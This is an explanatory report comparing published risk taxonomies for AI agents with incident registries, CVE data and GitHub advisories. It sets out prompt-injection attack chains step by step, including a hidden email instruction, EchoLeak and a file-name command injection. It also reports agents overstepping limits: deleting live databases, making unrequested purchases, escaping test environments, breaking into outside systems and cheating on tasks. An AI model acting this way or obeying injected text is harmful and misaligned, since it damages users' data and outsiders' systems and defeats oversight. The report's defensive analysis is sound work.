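# Which risk taxonomies for AI agents anticipate the incidents that occur

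## AI agents and three ways to list their risks

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools such as mail, a browser or a command line. A chatbot returns text for a person to act on, while an agent sends the message, runs the command or edits the file itself. Before deploying an agent, developers and security teams usually list what could go wrong so they can decide which safeguards to build and which tests to run. Since late 2024, several organisations have published lists of agent risks, and others have published procedures for drawing one up. Enough agents have now failed in public to check these lists and procedures against real incidents. The useful test is whether a list pointed to a failure beforehand, since it is much easier to find a heading for the failure afterwards.

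Agents differ in how much they do without asking. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 public records of agent failures and weaknesses, sorts them into four grades. An assistant acts within an exchange that a user started and has no continuing task of its own. An approval-gated copilot needs a person's confirmation before a consequential step. A semi-autonomous agent issues several consequential commands in a row within a delegated task. A fully autonomous agent runs in a loop, and nobody checks its actions before it takes them. The grade depends on what the agent did in the event, regardless of its marketing.

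### How agents fail

An AI office assistant might read an employee's incoming mail, keep notes for itself between sessions, send mail, and change company files and a database.

The assistant reaches the files and the database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a specification of the inputs it takes. The application that runs the agent puts these descriptions into the model's input. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the application passes it to the server, the server carries it out, and the result returns to the model as text. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) calls MCP the de facto standard for this.

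All of this text reaches the model through the same channel: the developer's instructions, the employee's request, the body of an email, a tool's description and its output. The model has no dependable way of telling which parts it may obey. Prompt injection takes advantage of that. The term refers to text that an agent reads and wrongly treats as instructions. The injection is direct if a user types it and indirect if it arrives in something the agent fetches, such as a web page or a mail. (Microsoft's documents call the indirect kind "cross-domain prompt injection", or XPIA.)

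Suppose an outsider sends the employee an email with a line in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to forward the current price list to a given address every month. The assistant reads the email as part of its job, and the model treats the line as an instruction. The assistant opens the price list with its credentials, sends it with its mail tool, and keeps the instruction in its notes for next month's session. Apart from the model's mistake, the company wanted the assistant to be able to do all of this. An assistant that could not email strangers would have leaked nothing, even if the model had made the same mistake.

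Kumar and colleagues treat agent failures as failures of a whole system, in which the model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools, untrusted content and delegated authority. This gives developers a wider choice of safeguards, since they can stop a failure at any of these points. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit whose contributors write guidance on software security. In a statement it published (OWASP, 2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity recommends starting with permissions, to limit in advance what a fooled agent can reach.

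An agent can do damage without being attacked. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The office assistant could do something similar if an employee asked it to clear out duplicate customers and it emptied the live table. These no-adversary failures involve permissions and tools, as the leaked price list does, but there is no hostile text to filter out.

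### Incidents, vulnerabilities and demonstrations

An incident is a recorded event in which an agent caused harm, nearly did, or was exploited. A vulnerability is a flaw in a product that somebody could exploit, whether or not anybody has. A demonstrated weakness is one that researchers have exploited in a controlled test. The three overlap, and reports on AI security often fail to distinguish them.

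Demonstrated attacks should be counted separately from realised harm, meaning cases where a real party suffered the consequence. In June 2025 researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, an attack in which a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out data without the user clicking anything in the email. The user only had to make some request to Copilot, which then retrieved the email. A paper on the attack has "real-world" in its title, but Kumar and colleagues record it as demonstrated because no source documents harm to a customer. They record the Replit deletion as realised harm. EchoLeak is good evidence that an attack is feasible, while the Replit case is evidence of what has already gone wrong, so a count that combines them measures neither feasibility nor past harm.

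CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public register of vulnerabilities in particular products, each with its own number. For example, CVE-2026-25253 is a flaw in the open-source agent framework OpenClaw that let an attacker run code on a victim's machine after a single click. Microsoft counts 99 CVE entries published in 2025 for software related to MCP. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a public list of types of weakness, such as failing to keep user input out of a system command. Thousands of CVE entries may share one CWE type.

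The CVE register suits software flaws better than model mistakes. A flaw in an MCP server has a vendor, a range of affected versions and usually a patch. When a model misreads a request and deletes a table using valid credentials, there may be nothing comparable to register, so anyone who judges a risk list by CVE entries alone will find little evidence about failures without an attacker.

### Fixed lists and procedures

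A taxonomy is a fixed, published list of risk categories, which might include "memory poisoning". An enumeration method is a procedure for listing the risks of one particular system, and it should produce results such as "an outsider's mail can write a standing instruction into the assistant's notes".

The two often work together. Microsoft advises people who build agents to take each category in its taxonomy and ask whether it can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it. With those questions attached, the list becomes a simple method. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) likewise applies an existing OWASP taxonomy to real systems made up of several agents. (Threat modelling is the security trade's name for working out in advance how a system could come under attack.)

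Taxonomies and methods need different kinds of evidence. A taxonomy has a date and a wording that anyone can compare with a later incident. The results of a method depend on who applies it, how much time they have and what they know about the system, so testing how well it works means giving it to analysts and counting what they find and miss.

### Where the analyst starts

Architecture-based approaches start from the system's components and the connections between them. The analyst draws a diagram of the office assistant, with boxes for the mailbox, the model, the notes, the MCP server and the database, and arrows for the data flows, then asks what could go wrong at each part. For example, the arrow from the mailbox to the model is suspect because strangers can write to the mailbox. STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, lists six kinds of threat to check for, and MAESTRO, a framework for agents,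 lists seven layers to examine. The analyst considers every component on the diagram but misses any that were left off it, and a diagram of parts does not by itself prompt the analyst to consider that the agent might misunderstand a request.

Threat-based approaches start from what attackers are known or expected to do. The analyst goes through a catalogue of attacks, such as the lists from OWASP and from Microsoft's AI Red Team (staff who attack the company's own AI systems to find flaws), and considers which would work on the assistant. A team that has never seen an agent attacked can therefore draw on other people's experience, and the entries often include countermeasures. However, a catalogue covers only what its compilers had seen or imagined by the time it was published. A pure catalogue of attacks also has no category for the emptied customer table, since there was no attacker.

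Hazard-based approaches start from the losses to be prevented and work back to their causes, whether or not an attacker is involved. For the office assistant, the company might name two losses, the leak of confidential data and the disappearance of customer records. The analyst then asks which of the assistant's actions could cause each loss and what could lead it to take them. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, the analyst does this by examining how control actions become unsafe. Deleting the live table counts as an unsafe action whether the cause was a hidden instruction, an ambiguous request or an out-of-date note. But the analyst must understand the business fairly well to name the losses, and may miss the particular coding flaw that an attacker would use.

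Many published lists mix these starting points. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, organizes MAESTRO around seven layers of an agent's architecture, but lists threats under each layer. Most of these threats are attacks, though a few, such as an inaccurate description of what an agent can do, need no attacker. According to its *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper*, Microsoft developed the first version of its taxonomy through a failure mode and effects analysis. In this engineering technique, analysts ask how each part of a system can fail and what would follow. Microsoft also drew on its own attacks on agents and on interviews with outside practitioners, and put security and safety failures into one list. OWASP's ten categories for agents include an attack (goal hijack), a part of the system (the supply chain) and a way in which faults spread (cascading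 failures). If an incident matches a risk already on one of these lists, it may therefore take some work to tell which starting point led to that risk being included.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how good an analyst's list is. Precision is the share of the listed risks that are valid, and recall is the share of the valid risks that the analyst listed.

Suppose an analyst lists 10 risks for the office assistant, 8 of them are valid, and 16 valid risks exist in total. Precision is 8/10, or 80%, and recall is 8/16, or 50%. The two invalid entries will waste time, and the eight missed risks will go without a safeguard unless something else catches them.

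A second analyst might list 40 risks, 14 of them valid. Recall rises to 14/16, about 88%, while precision falls to 14/40, or 35%. Most teams reviewing an assistant that can empty a database would presumably rather sift through 26 false entries than miss half of the real risks. A team with only one afternoon for the review might prefer the shorter list.

Recall is hard to measure because nobody knows how many valid risks a real system has. Researchers who run experiments therefore measure recall against a reference list, such as one compiled by experts. If an analyst finds a valid risk that the experts overlooked, it doesn't raise recall and may even lower precision, because it may be counted as a false positive.

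Incident records offer a different check. If an agent fails in a way that matches no entry, the list has missed a valid risk, so incidents can expose poor recall. They provide very little evidence about precision, because a listed risk with no recorded incidents may be imaginary, rare, well guarded against or unreported.

### Publications from 2024 to 2026

A list can only anticipate incidents that happen after it is published, so the order of publication matters. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

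- 17 November 2024: OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* (2024) covers applications built on large language models in general.
- 15 December 2024: OWASP (2024) announces a separate initiative for securing agents.
- February 2025: Huang publishes MAESTRO on the 6th. In the same month OWASP begins to release its guidance on agents, whose basic threat list is *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*.
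- April 2025: OWASP's guide to threat modelling for multi-agent systems appears on the 23rd, and version 1.0 of Microsoft's taxonomy in the same month.
- September 2025: ATLAS gains techniques aimed specifically at agents, which MITRE developed with Zenity, as MITRE's *Updates* (2025) record.
- 9 December 2025: Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce OWASP's ten categories for agents, together with version 1.1 of the threat list.
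- May 2026: MITRE (2026) reports more than 45 new ATLAS techniques and sub-techniques from one project, and a move to monthly releases.
- 4 June 2026: Microsoft issues version 2.0 of its taxonomy, with seven new categories.
- 3 August 2026: OWASP (2026) publishes a new Top 10 for language-model applications.

For the August list, OWASP compared its experts' ranking with thousands of recorded incidents. The two evidently differ on prompt injection, which kept first place even though relatively few recorded incidents involve it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

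Most of the revisions in autumn 2026 were to related documents. MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK, its general catalogue of attackers' behaviour, on 13 October, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) list AI-focused techniques among the additions. OWASP published *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026), a guide to building and defending agents, on 10 November. ATLAS now changes so often that a comparison with an incident has to name the release, such as version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026). The December 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for agents is still current.

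## What the incident registries record

Few laws require anyone to report the failure of an AI agent, so the public record consists mostly of what journalists, security researchers and companies chose to publish. Anyone checking a risk taxonomy against real incidents has to use this record. Its most detailed part is the Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues froze for analysis on 5 September 2026.

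### Building the Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 channels, including general AI incident databases, vulnerability advisories, vendors' disclosures, threat-intelligence reports, academic demonstrations and court records. They found 602 candidates, some of which described the same event. The team proposed links between candidates that had the same identifier, the same source, the same vendor and date, or similar titles, and a curator reviewed every proposed link. Merging removed 115 duplicates and left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026.

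Kumar and colleagues admitted a record only if they could retrieve a web page and quote a passage from it, word for word, that established the event or weakness. They left 52 leads without such support out of every statistic. The event also had to involve something specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority, which rules out deepfakes, biased model output and disputes over training data. The quotations prove only that somebody made the claims, and the team did not reproduce the attacks or confirm the accounts. Thirty of the records rest on secondary reports.

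One record may cover a single deleted database or a malware campaign with thousands of victims. Percentages from the registry are therefore shares of records and don't measure how many people or companies were affected.

Each record is labelled separately for who acted and whether anyone was harmed. The agent acted in 380 of the 487 records. In 69 the AI system was the target, in 36 a person acted on its output, and in 2 somebody only elicited a response from it. An exploit shown on a live product counts as demonstrated unless it affected somebody. One curator assigned or settled the initial labels, and a second reviewer checked every record with those labels in view. Nobody has measured how often two people labelling independently would agree. The team flagged 113 records in which who acted is debatable. Under the published labels, 33% of the records in which an agent acted involve realised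 harm, but that share could be between 27% and 42% depending on how one resolves the debatable records.

### Harm by route of disclosure

The registry also records how each event became public. "In the wild" means that attackers used or tried something against real targets. "Responsible disclosure" means that somebody reported a flaw in a released product, usually to the vendor first. The right half of the table covers only records in which a system built on generative AI took the action itself, since these are closest to the office assistant.

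| How the event became public | All records | With realised harm | Generative agent acted | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) | 56 | 44 (79%) |
| Failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 (95%) | 38 | 34 (89%) |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 (1%) | 164 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) | 78 | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 487 | 184 (38%) | 336 | 81 (24%) |

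How an incident was disclosed nearly always indicates whether it harmed anyone. Researchers generally publish a flaw before it has hurt anybody, whereas a deleted database makes the news because somebody lost data. There are five exceptions. In one, a research demonstration, the researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented.

The overall figure of 38% therefore depends on the mix of routes. If researchers had published twice as many responsible disclosures, with the same tiny share involving harm, the total would rise to 686 records, 186 of them harmful. The figure would fall to 27% even though no agent had become safer. Estimating the risk of deployment would require the number of agents in use, or of tasks they carried out, and the registry has neither. The 84% for attacks in the wild is not a success rate, because failed attacks that go unnoticed are seldom reported.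 Similarly, NASA warns that its voluntary reporting system for flight safety cannot show how often incidents happen.

Kumar and colleagues' breakdowns imply that 44 of the 92 failures without an adversary involve physical machines, such as robots, that use no generative AI, and that in ten more the agent was not the one that acted. The other 38 involve software agents of the kind that companies now deploy, and harm occurred in 34 of them. Those 34 make up about two in five of the 81 harmful events in which a generative agent acted. A catalogue that lists only attacks misses all 34, although the true share of agent failures that have no attacker could be much higher or lower.

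Realised harm is also more common in records of more autonomous agents, but most of the difference disappears after adjusting for how incidents were disclosed. Among the 336 records, the share with realised harm is 8% for assistants, 8% for approval-gated copilots, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. However, 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full catalogue so that every grade had the same mix of disclosure routes, the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. These adjusted figures are uncertain because the full catalogue has only three copilot records that are attacks in the wild or failures without an adversary.

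### A benchmark compared with the registry

The registry is better suited to finding gaps in a test. Kumar and colleagues show this with InjecAgent, a benchmark that measures whether agents fall for indirect prompt injection. InjecAgent combines 17 tools a user might use with 62 attacker instructions, which gives 1,054 cases. In every case, the agent calls a tool and finds the attacker's instruction in the reply.

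Kumar and colleagues then assigned each case to one of the registry's 12 "surfaces", the parts or types of system where an event can take place. They assigned 434 cases to office assistants, 434 to browser agents and 186 to coding agents. They assigned none to the other nine surfaces, which include MCP servers, memory stores and multi-agent systems. This required some interpretation, because InjecAgent runs all its cases in one generic test program, so they chose surfaces by the type of product in which each tool would normally appear.

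All 1,054 InjecAgent cases involve an attacker, so an agent could pass every one and still delete every record in the customer table by mistake. To test for such mistakes, a developer would have to vary conditions such as the workload, the agent's permissions and the state of the data, without including any hostile text. InjecAgent was designed to test prompt injection, so this gap is a problem only for a team that treats a good score as evidence of general safety. The audit also covers only one benchmark. Of the others that Kumar and colleagues discuss, AgentDojo has 629 security cases that involve an attacker, and AgentHarm tests whether agents refuse harmful requests. Neither tests for mistakes that an agent makes on its own.

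### Failures between agents and people

Two older databases cover AI failures of every kind. The AI Incident Database (AIID) includes alleged harms and near-harms involving an AI system. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also includes events that could have caused harm. Both depend heavily on press coverage. AIID groups the reports about one event under a single number. For example, an entry for 26 July 2026 combines four reports, including a Reuters article and an account from the British government's AI Security Institute.

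Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the OECD's definition of an incident requires harm that has already occurred, while AIID's and AIAAIC's do not. They also find no settled answer to whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used both databases to study how agents fail the people who use or encounter them. On 17 June 2026, AIAAIC held 2,249 records and AIID held 1,505. In a subset of the records, 20 AIAAIC titles and 16 AIID titles contained the word "agent", and only six incidents appeared in both databases. Someone reading AIID alone would therefore have seen 16 of the 30 distinct incidents.

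Wang and colleagues searched the databases for 98 agent products by name, for the "agentic" tag, and for "agent" or "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They read the linked sources and excluded 255 because the system was not an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure did not arise between the agent and people. This left 695 incidents. They also screened 280 of the records the search had not returned and found 23 that qualified. At that rate, the databases would contain roughly 230 more.

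From the incidents they derived 12 types of failure. An incident can belong to several.

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Incidents | Of these, high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | The agent does more than the user delegated | 261 | 91 |
| Unclear provenance | Users cannot tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| Undetected failure | An error spreads before anyone notices | 152 | 38 |
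| Unclear agent role | Users do not know that they face an AI, or in what role | 88 | 25 |
| Insufficient control | Users cannot easily pause or constrain the agent | 81 | 36 |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but too late to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| Behavioural drift | The agent departs from its role over repeated use | 56 | 13 |
| Unhealthy dependency | Users rely on the agent for support or judgement | 54 | 5 |
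| Overextended authority | Old permissions carry over into new activities | 44 | 28 |
| Failed intervention or handoff | An attempt to stop the agent does not work | 42 | 17 |
| No effective repair | Nobody can undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 |
| Limited visibility | Users cannot see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |

The right-hand column is the most relevant to agents that use tools. Wang and colleagues define an agent broadly enough to include companion chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot. In 453 of the 695 incidents, the user took part in each step. Wang and colleagues class the other 242 as high autonomy, meaning the system took the lead between points of human involvement.

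In a typical boundary violation, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen on his card for about $31. Nobody intervened in time when a coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds.

Some of these types include both attacks and mistakes. Wang and colleagues file the PocketOS deletion under the same type as a case in which somebody tricked a financial firm's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records. The export required no approval. Requiring an approval that the agent could not bypass might have prevented either incident.

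Unlike the registry's labels, those of Wang and colleagues have been tested for reliability. Two researchers independently coded 139 incidents, and their agreement on the failure types ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But the researchers built the categories from the incidents, so the good fit doesn't show that the categories would have predicted them. Wang and colleagues also report that all 12 types occur at both low and high autonomy, and acknowledge that this partly reflects a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases. A collection made up mostly of incidents involving highly autonomous agents might have produced different types.

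The registries record few of the details that a designer of safeguards would want. Neither AIID nor AIAAIC has a field for how many actions the agent took after the last human input, whether there was an approval step, or whether anyone could undo the result. The Agent Incident Registry has fields for some of this, but often no information to fill them. For 390 of its 487 records, the sources do not show how any safeguard performed, and the field for the agent's level of tool access is empty in every record. Readers can often learn that an agent deleted a database, but not whether it should have had permission to do so.

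### Selection effects

One researcher's independent website, embracethered.com, is the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative agent acted, and none of the 75 involves realised harm. Excluding them raises the share with realised harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a chart from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. This difference may reflect little more than how much each company published about its failures. Another 18 cases come from METR's own tests, which found more than 100 solutions that amounted to cheating. METR listed the ones it found most interesting.

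News coverage adds further bias. Wang and colleagues expect their material to over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English. Kumar and colleagues also searched in English. Failures that companies catch internally rarely reach either collection, and there is almost no public record of safeguards that work.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced AI models, gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting incidents. They also note that no standards yet exist for AI incidents, which makes voluntary reports hard to compare.

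Kumar and colleagues also disclose a conflict of interest in both collecting and coding the registry's data, because their employer sells agent-security products. Such a company could gain from making agents look dangerous. Their strict rule for realised harm works against that incentive by keeping 280 disclosures and demonstrations out of the harm count. Their choice of where to search is harder for an outsider to check. A correction process independent of the employer was planned but not running when they froze the data.

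### Counts from company logs

Developers can search logs of what their agents did, which are far more complete than the public databases. Few seem to have searched those logs on a large scale for unauthorised actions before 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and on 30 July published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which reports three break-ins at other organisations.

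That first review covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed, which screened roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Anthropic's model Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

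Unlike the registries' counts, this count has a denominator, but four in 481 million would be misleading as a failure rate. The transcripts come largely from tests and training, and all four incidents happened in tests from one outside partner, where a configuration error had left the agents connected to the internet. Without that connection, they could hardly have broken into another company's systems. The count also depends on how well Claude recognises misconduct by other copies of itself.

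OpenAI's figures were still changing in September. *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) cites one person briefed on the company's review, who put the total at about two dozen incidents by the middle of the month. More than 15 had become public, and outside researchers had uncovered many of the incidents. By 26 September, OpenAI had warned over 100 organisations about its agents' activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). This number can't be compared directly with the incident count, since one incident may affect several organisations. The review covers around 50 petabytes of data, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026), and OpenAI expects it to take months.

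*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published on the news site Axios the same day, reported a much larger number. Unnamed sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months. These include failed attempts and tests in which the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour, and most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Such totals accumulate quickly when developers run hundreds of thousands of tests. In one experiment, for instance, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model could complete its task only by escaping its test environment, and it tried to do so in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 incidents of this kind.

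Most of the events in the Axios figure would fail the registry's admission rules because they have no public source, and many would count as tests of a model's limits under any definition. The figure therefore doesn't show that the registry's 487 records are about 1% of the true total. The Axios events are closer to the near misses that airlines collect, and Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting these.

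Some of the missing events affected outsiders, though. Seetharaman and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health data portal in June. OpenAI discovered the break-in in August, and the public learned of it on 23 September, when the Australian prime minister spoke about it at the United Nations. By then Kumar and colleagues had frozen their data.

Disclosures do not always include the details a registry needs. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious cases, such as agents submitting sensitive forms on real websites or getting around a paywall. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. An outsider can therefore tell roughly what the agents did but would struggle to establish which safeguards they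 got past.

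## What vulnerability disclosures show about agent software

Vulnerability disclosures contain much of the technical detail that incident reports leave out. A typical one gives the product, the affected versions, the type of flaw and often the code change that fixed it. Almost none of the disclosures in the Agent Incident Registry involved realised harm, so they are better evidence of how people build agent software than of what has gone wrong in use.

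### Advisories on GitHub

GitHub, a site where developers share and maintain code, lets a project's maintainers publish security advisories about their own software. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026) describes how maintainers can discuss a flaw and prepare a fix in private, then publish an advisory, which GitHub reviews and adds to a central database. The reviewed part of the database covers only packages from the software registries that GitHub supports, so it will mostly leave out agents that companies offer only as online services.

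Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched the text and metadata of advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" and "mcp". They found 295 advisories affecting 133 packages. Since a keyword match does not make a package an AI product, they also read each package's documentation, and judged that 84 packages, with 226 advisories, existed mainly to run or coordinate language models. Another 16, with 34 advisories, were general tools that often appear in AI systems, and the remaining 33 had little to do with language models. The first group includes software that only runs a model, such as vLLM, so the results describe the software around agents as well as agents themselves.

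About 65% of the advisories had a severity rating of high or critical, and about a fifth had no fix when the team collected them. The most common CWE types were familiar ones:

- Code injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as code, appeared 24 times.
- Command injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a command, appeared 22 times under the general type and 19 times under the one for operating-system commands.
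- Unsafe deserialisation, in which a program rebuilds stored data without checking it and may run code hidden inside, appeared 22 times.
- Cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs an attacker's script, appeared 19 times.
- Path traversal, in which a file path leads outside the permitted folder, appeared 18 times.

Shifat and colleagues found no new class of implementation-level weakness specific to language models. However, the CWE field in an advisory accepts only types already on the list, so a new kind of flaw would probably be filed under the closest existing type. The labels can also be wrong. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026), an audit of the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw that developers fixed by removing a Python function that runs text as code. The NVD had labelled the flaw as an injection into a database query, although the software involved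 no query language.

Both labels in that example are forms of injection, so the error would not change a count of injection flaws. Errors like this make the exact ranking of CWE types uncertain, but they give little reason to doubt that ordinary coding mistakes dominate these advisories. Existing tools for finding such mistakes should therefore remain useful for agent software.

### OWASP labels for 100 advisories

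A CWE label describes the mistake in the code, and GitHub's advisories have no field for whether a language model played a part. To fill this gap, Shifat and colleagues randomly sampled 100 of the 260 advisories that concerned language-model packages or tools often used with them. Two of the researchers independently labelled each advisory with categories from OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications, and an advisory could receive several labels.

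| OWASP category | Advisories | Most frequent CWE type with this label |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 | Operating-system command injection (9) |
| Excessive agency | 20 | Command injection (8) |
| Prompt injection | 18 | Command injection (5) |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 | None more than three times |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 | Allocation of resources without limits (5) |
| Improper output handling | 12 | Command injection (4) |
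| Data and model poisoning | 7 | Unsafe deserialisation (4) |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 | None more than three times |
| System prompt leakage | 0 | – |
| Misinformation | 0 | – |

Before the annotators discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa and 0.95 on Gwet's AC1, another measure that corrects for chance. Either figure indicates that they applied the categories fairly consistently. The gap probably arises because most categories do not apply to most advisories (the final labels number 136 out of a possible 1,000). When nearly all the correct answers are "no", kappa makes a larger correction for chance agreement than AC1 does.

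Of the 100 advisories, 37 carry several labels and 63 carry one. Annotators used a "miscellaneous" label for advisories that matched none of the ten categories, and the published counts imply that they used it at least eight times. The ten categories were assigned 136 times in total. The 37 advisories with several labels account for at least 81 of those assignments, since seven of them have three or more labels, which leaves at most 55 for the other 63 advisories. The ten categories therefore cover at most 92% of this sample.

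Broad categories make high coverage easier to reach. Almost any flaw in a shared package is a supply-chain risk for the people who build on it, so the 44 supply-chain labels may reflect that GitHub's database covers packages. These 44 advisories involve many CWE types, from missing authentication to database injection. A developer who reads "supply chain" on a list would know to check dependencies, but not which of these flaws to look for.

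OWASP's definition of "excessive agency" covers any harmful action by a model with too much autonomy or too many permissions, which would include the office assistant emptying the customer table by mistake. In the 20 advisories, though, the label mostly accompanies command injection and similar flaws that an attacker could exploit. The advisories are evidence that excessive permissions make attacks worse, but they provide very little evidence about how often agents misuse their permissions without an attacker.

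### From a prompt to a command

Of these advisories, 18 are labelled as prompt injection, and 13 of those are also labelled as improper output handling, excessive agency or both. Shifat and colleagues describe a recurring chain in which an attacker's text influences a tool's input and then reaches a command.

Suppose the office assistant has a tool that converts documents to another format. The attack could proceed as follows:

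1. An outsider sends an email asking the assistant to convert an attachment and save it under a particular name. The name contains characters that have a special meaning on the server's command line.
2. The model treats the email as an instruction and outputs a request to use the conversion tool, with the attacker's file name as one of the arguments.
3. The application passes the request to the tool's server without checking whether the name is acceptable.
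4. The server builds a command by joining the name of the conversion program and the file name into one line of text.
5. The operating system reads part of the file name as a second command and runs it with the server's permissions.

An advisory about this flaw would probably list it as command injection, which accurately describes the fourth step. The developer can fix it by passing the file name to the program as a separate piece of data. After the patch, the model will still follow instructions in the email, so the same outsider can ask it to send out the price list, which requires no coding mistake. A team that tracks only the advisory could easily conclude that the patch has fixed the whole problem.

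### Flaws in MCP software

For *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) searched the CVE register for "MCP" and "Model Context Protocol" in entries disclosed between January 2025 and February 2026, and found 119 entries. Removing duplicates and entries that the register had reserved or rejected left 108. They excluded 72 of these because they judged that "MCP" stood for something else, such as a chip component. They also dropped eight that mentioned the protocol only in passing and four with incomplete or unconfirmed information, which left a dataset of 24.

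Seven of the 24 flaws are command injection, five are path traversal and four are remote code execution (an attacker running code on somebody else's machine). He and colleagues trace 18 of the 24 to poor input validation, four to weak access control and three to gaps in the protocol itself, with some overlap. Eleven flaws are in servers, eight in client applications and five in the shared libraries that developers use to build both.

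At least one of the 24 entries was included by mistake. MITRE's *CVE-2025-68205* (2025) describes a bug in a Linux audio driver whose name happens to contain "mcp". He et al. had two researchers review a sample of 30 excluded entries, but that review could not catch entries that were wrongly included. The team gives this entry no root cause, so removing it would not change the count of 18 input-validation cases.

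### The mcp-server-git flaws

Three of the 24 are in mcp-server-git, Anthropic's official MCP server for Git, which records a software project's history. Kennedy (2026) notes in *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure* that Anthropic offered the server as a reference implementation, so other developers may have copied its code. Whoever sets up the server can restrict it to one repository (one project's folder and history).

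Two of the flaws let requests reach outside the permitted repository. The tool for creating a repository accepted any location on the machine (CVE-2025-68143), and the server did not properly check whether the paths in other requests lay inside the permitted repository (CVE-2025-68145). The third flaw was that the server passed some arguments to Git's command line unchecked, so a value meant to name a version of the code could instead act as an option and change what Git did (CVE-2025-68144). All three are critical according to He and colleagues, who advise users to install version 2025.12.17 or later.

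Kennedy explains that an attacker without access to the victim's machine could hide instructions in a project's README file, a bug report or a web page, and wait for a coding agent to read them. If the model followed them, it would call the vulnerable tools with arguments the attacker had chosen. The security company Cyata put together an attack chain that also required a second MCP server, which gives access to files. Reviewing each server separately might miss the most serious consequence, because it depends on which tools a developer has connected to the same agent.

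### Why the MCP counts differ

Microsoft reports 99 MCP-related CVE entries for 2025 but doesn't list them or explain how they were counted. The figure may come from Arve Kjoelen, a former chief information security officer at McAfee. *MCP Security Through the Lens of CVE Data and Breach Analysis*, a page by the security vendor Helmet, describes his analysis of 99 such entries from the same year.

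A third count, with a published method, is close to Microsoft's. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues searched 330,239 CVE entries by keyword and had a language model check the matches. They found 95 entries for MCP servers in 2025, and 263 for agentic AI more generally. The two figures may overlap because an entry could belong to several categories.

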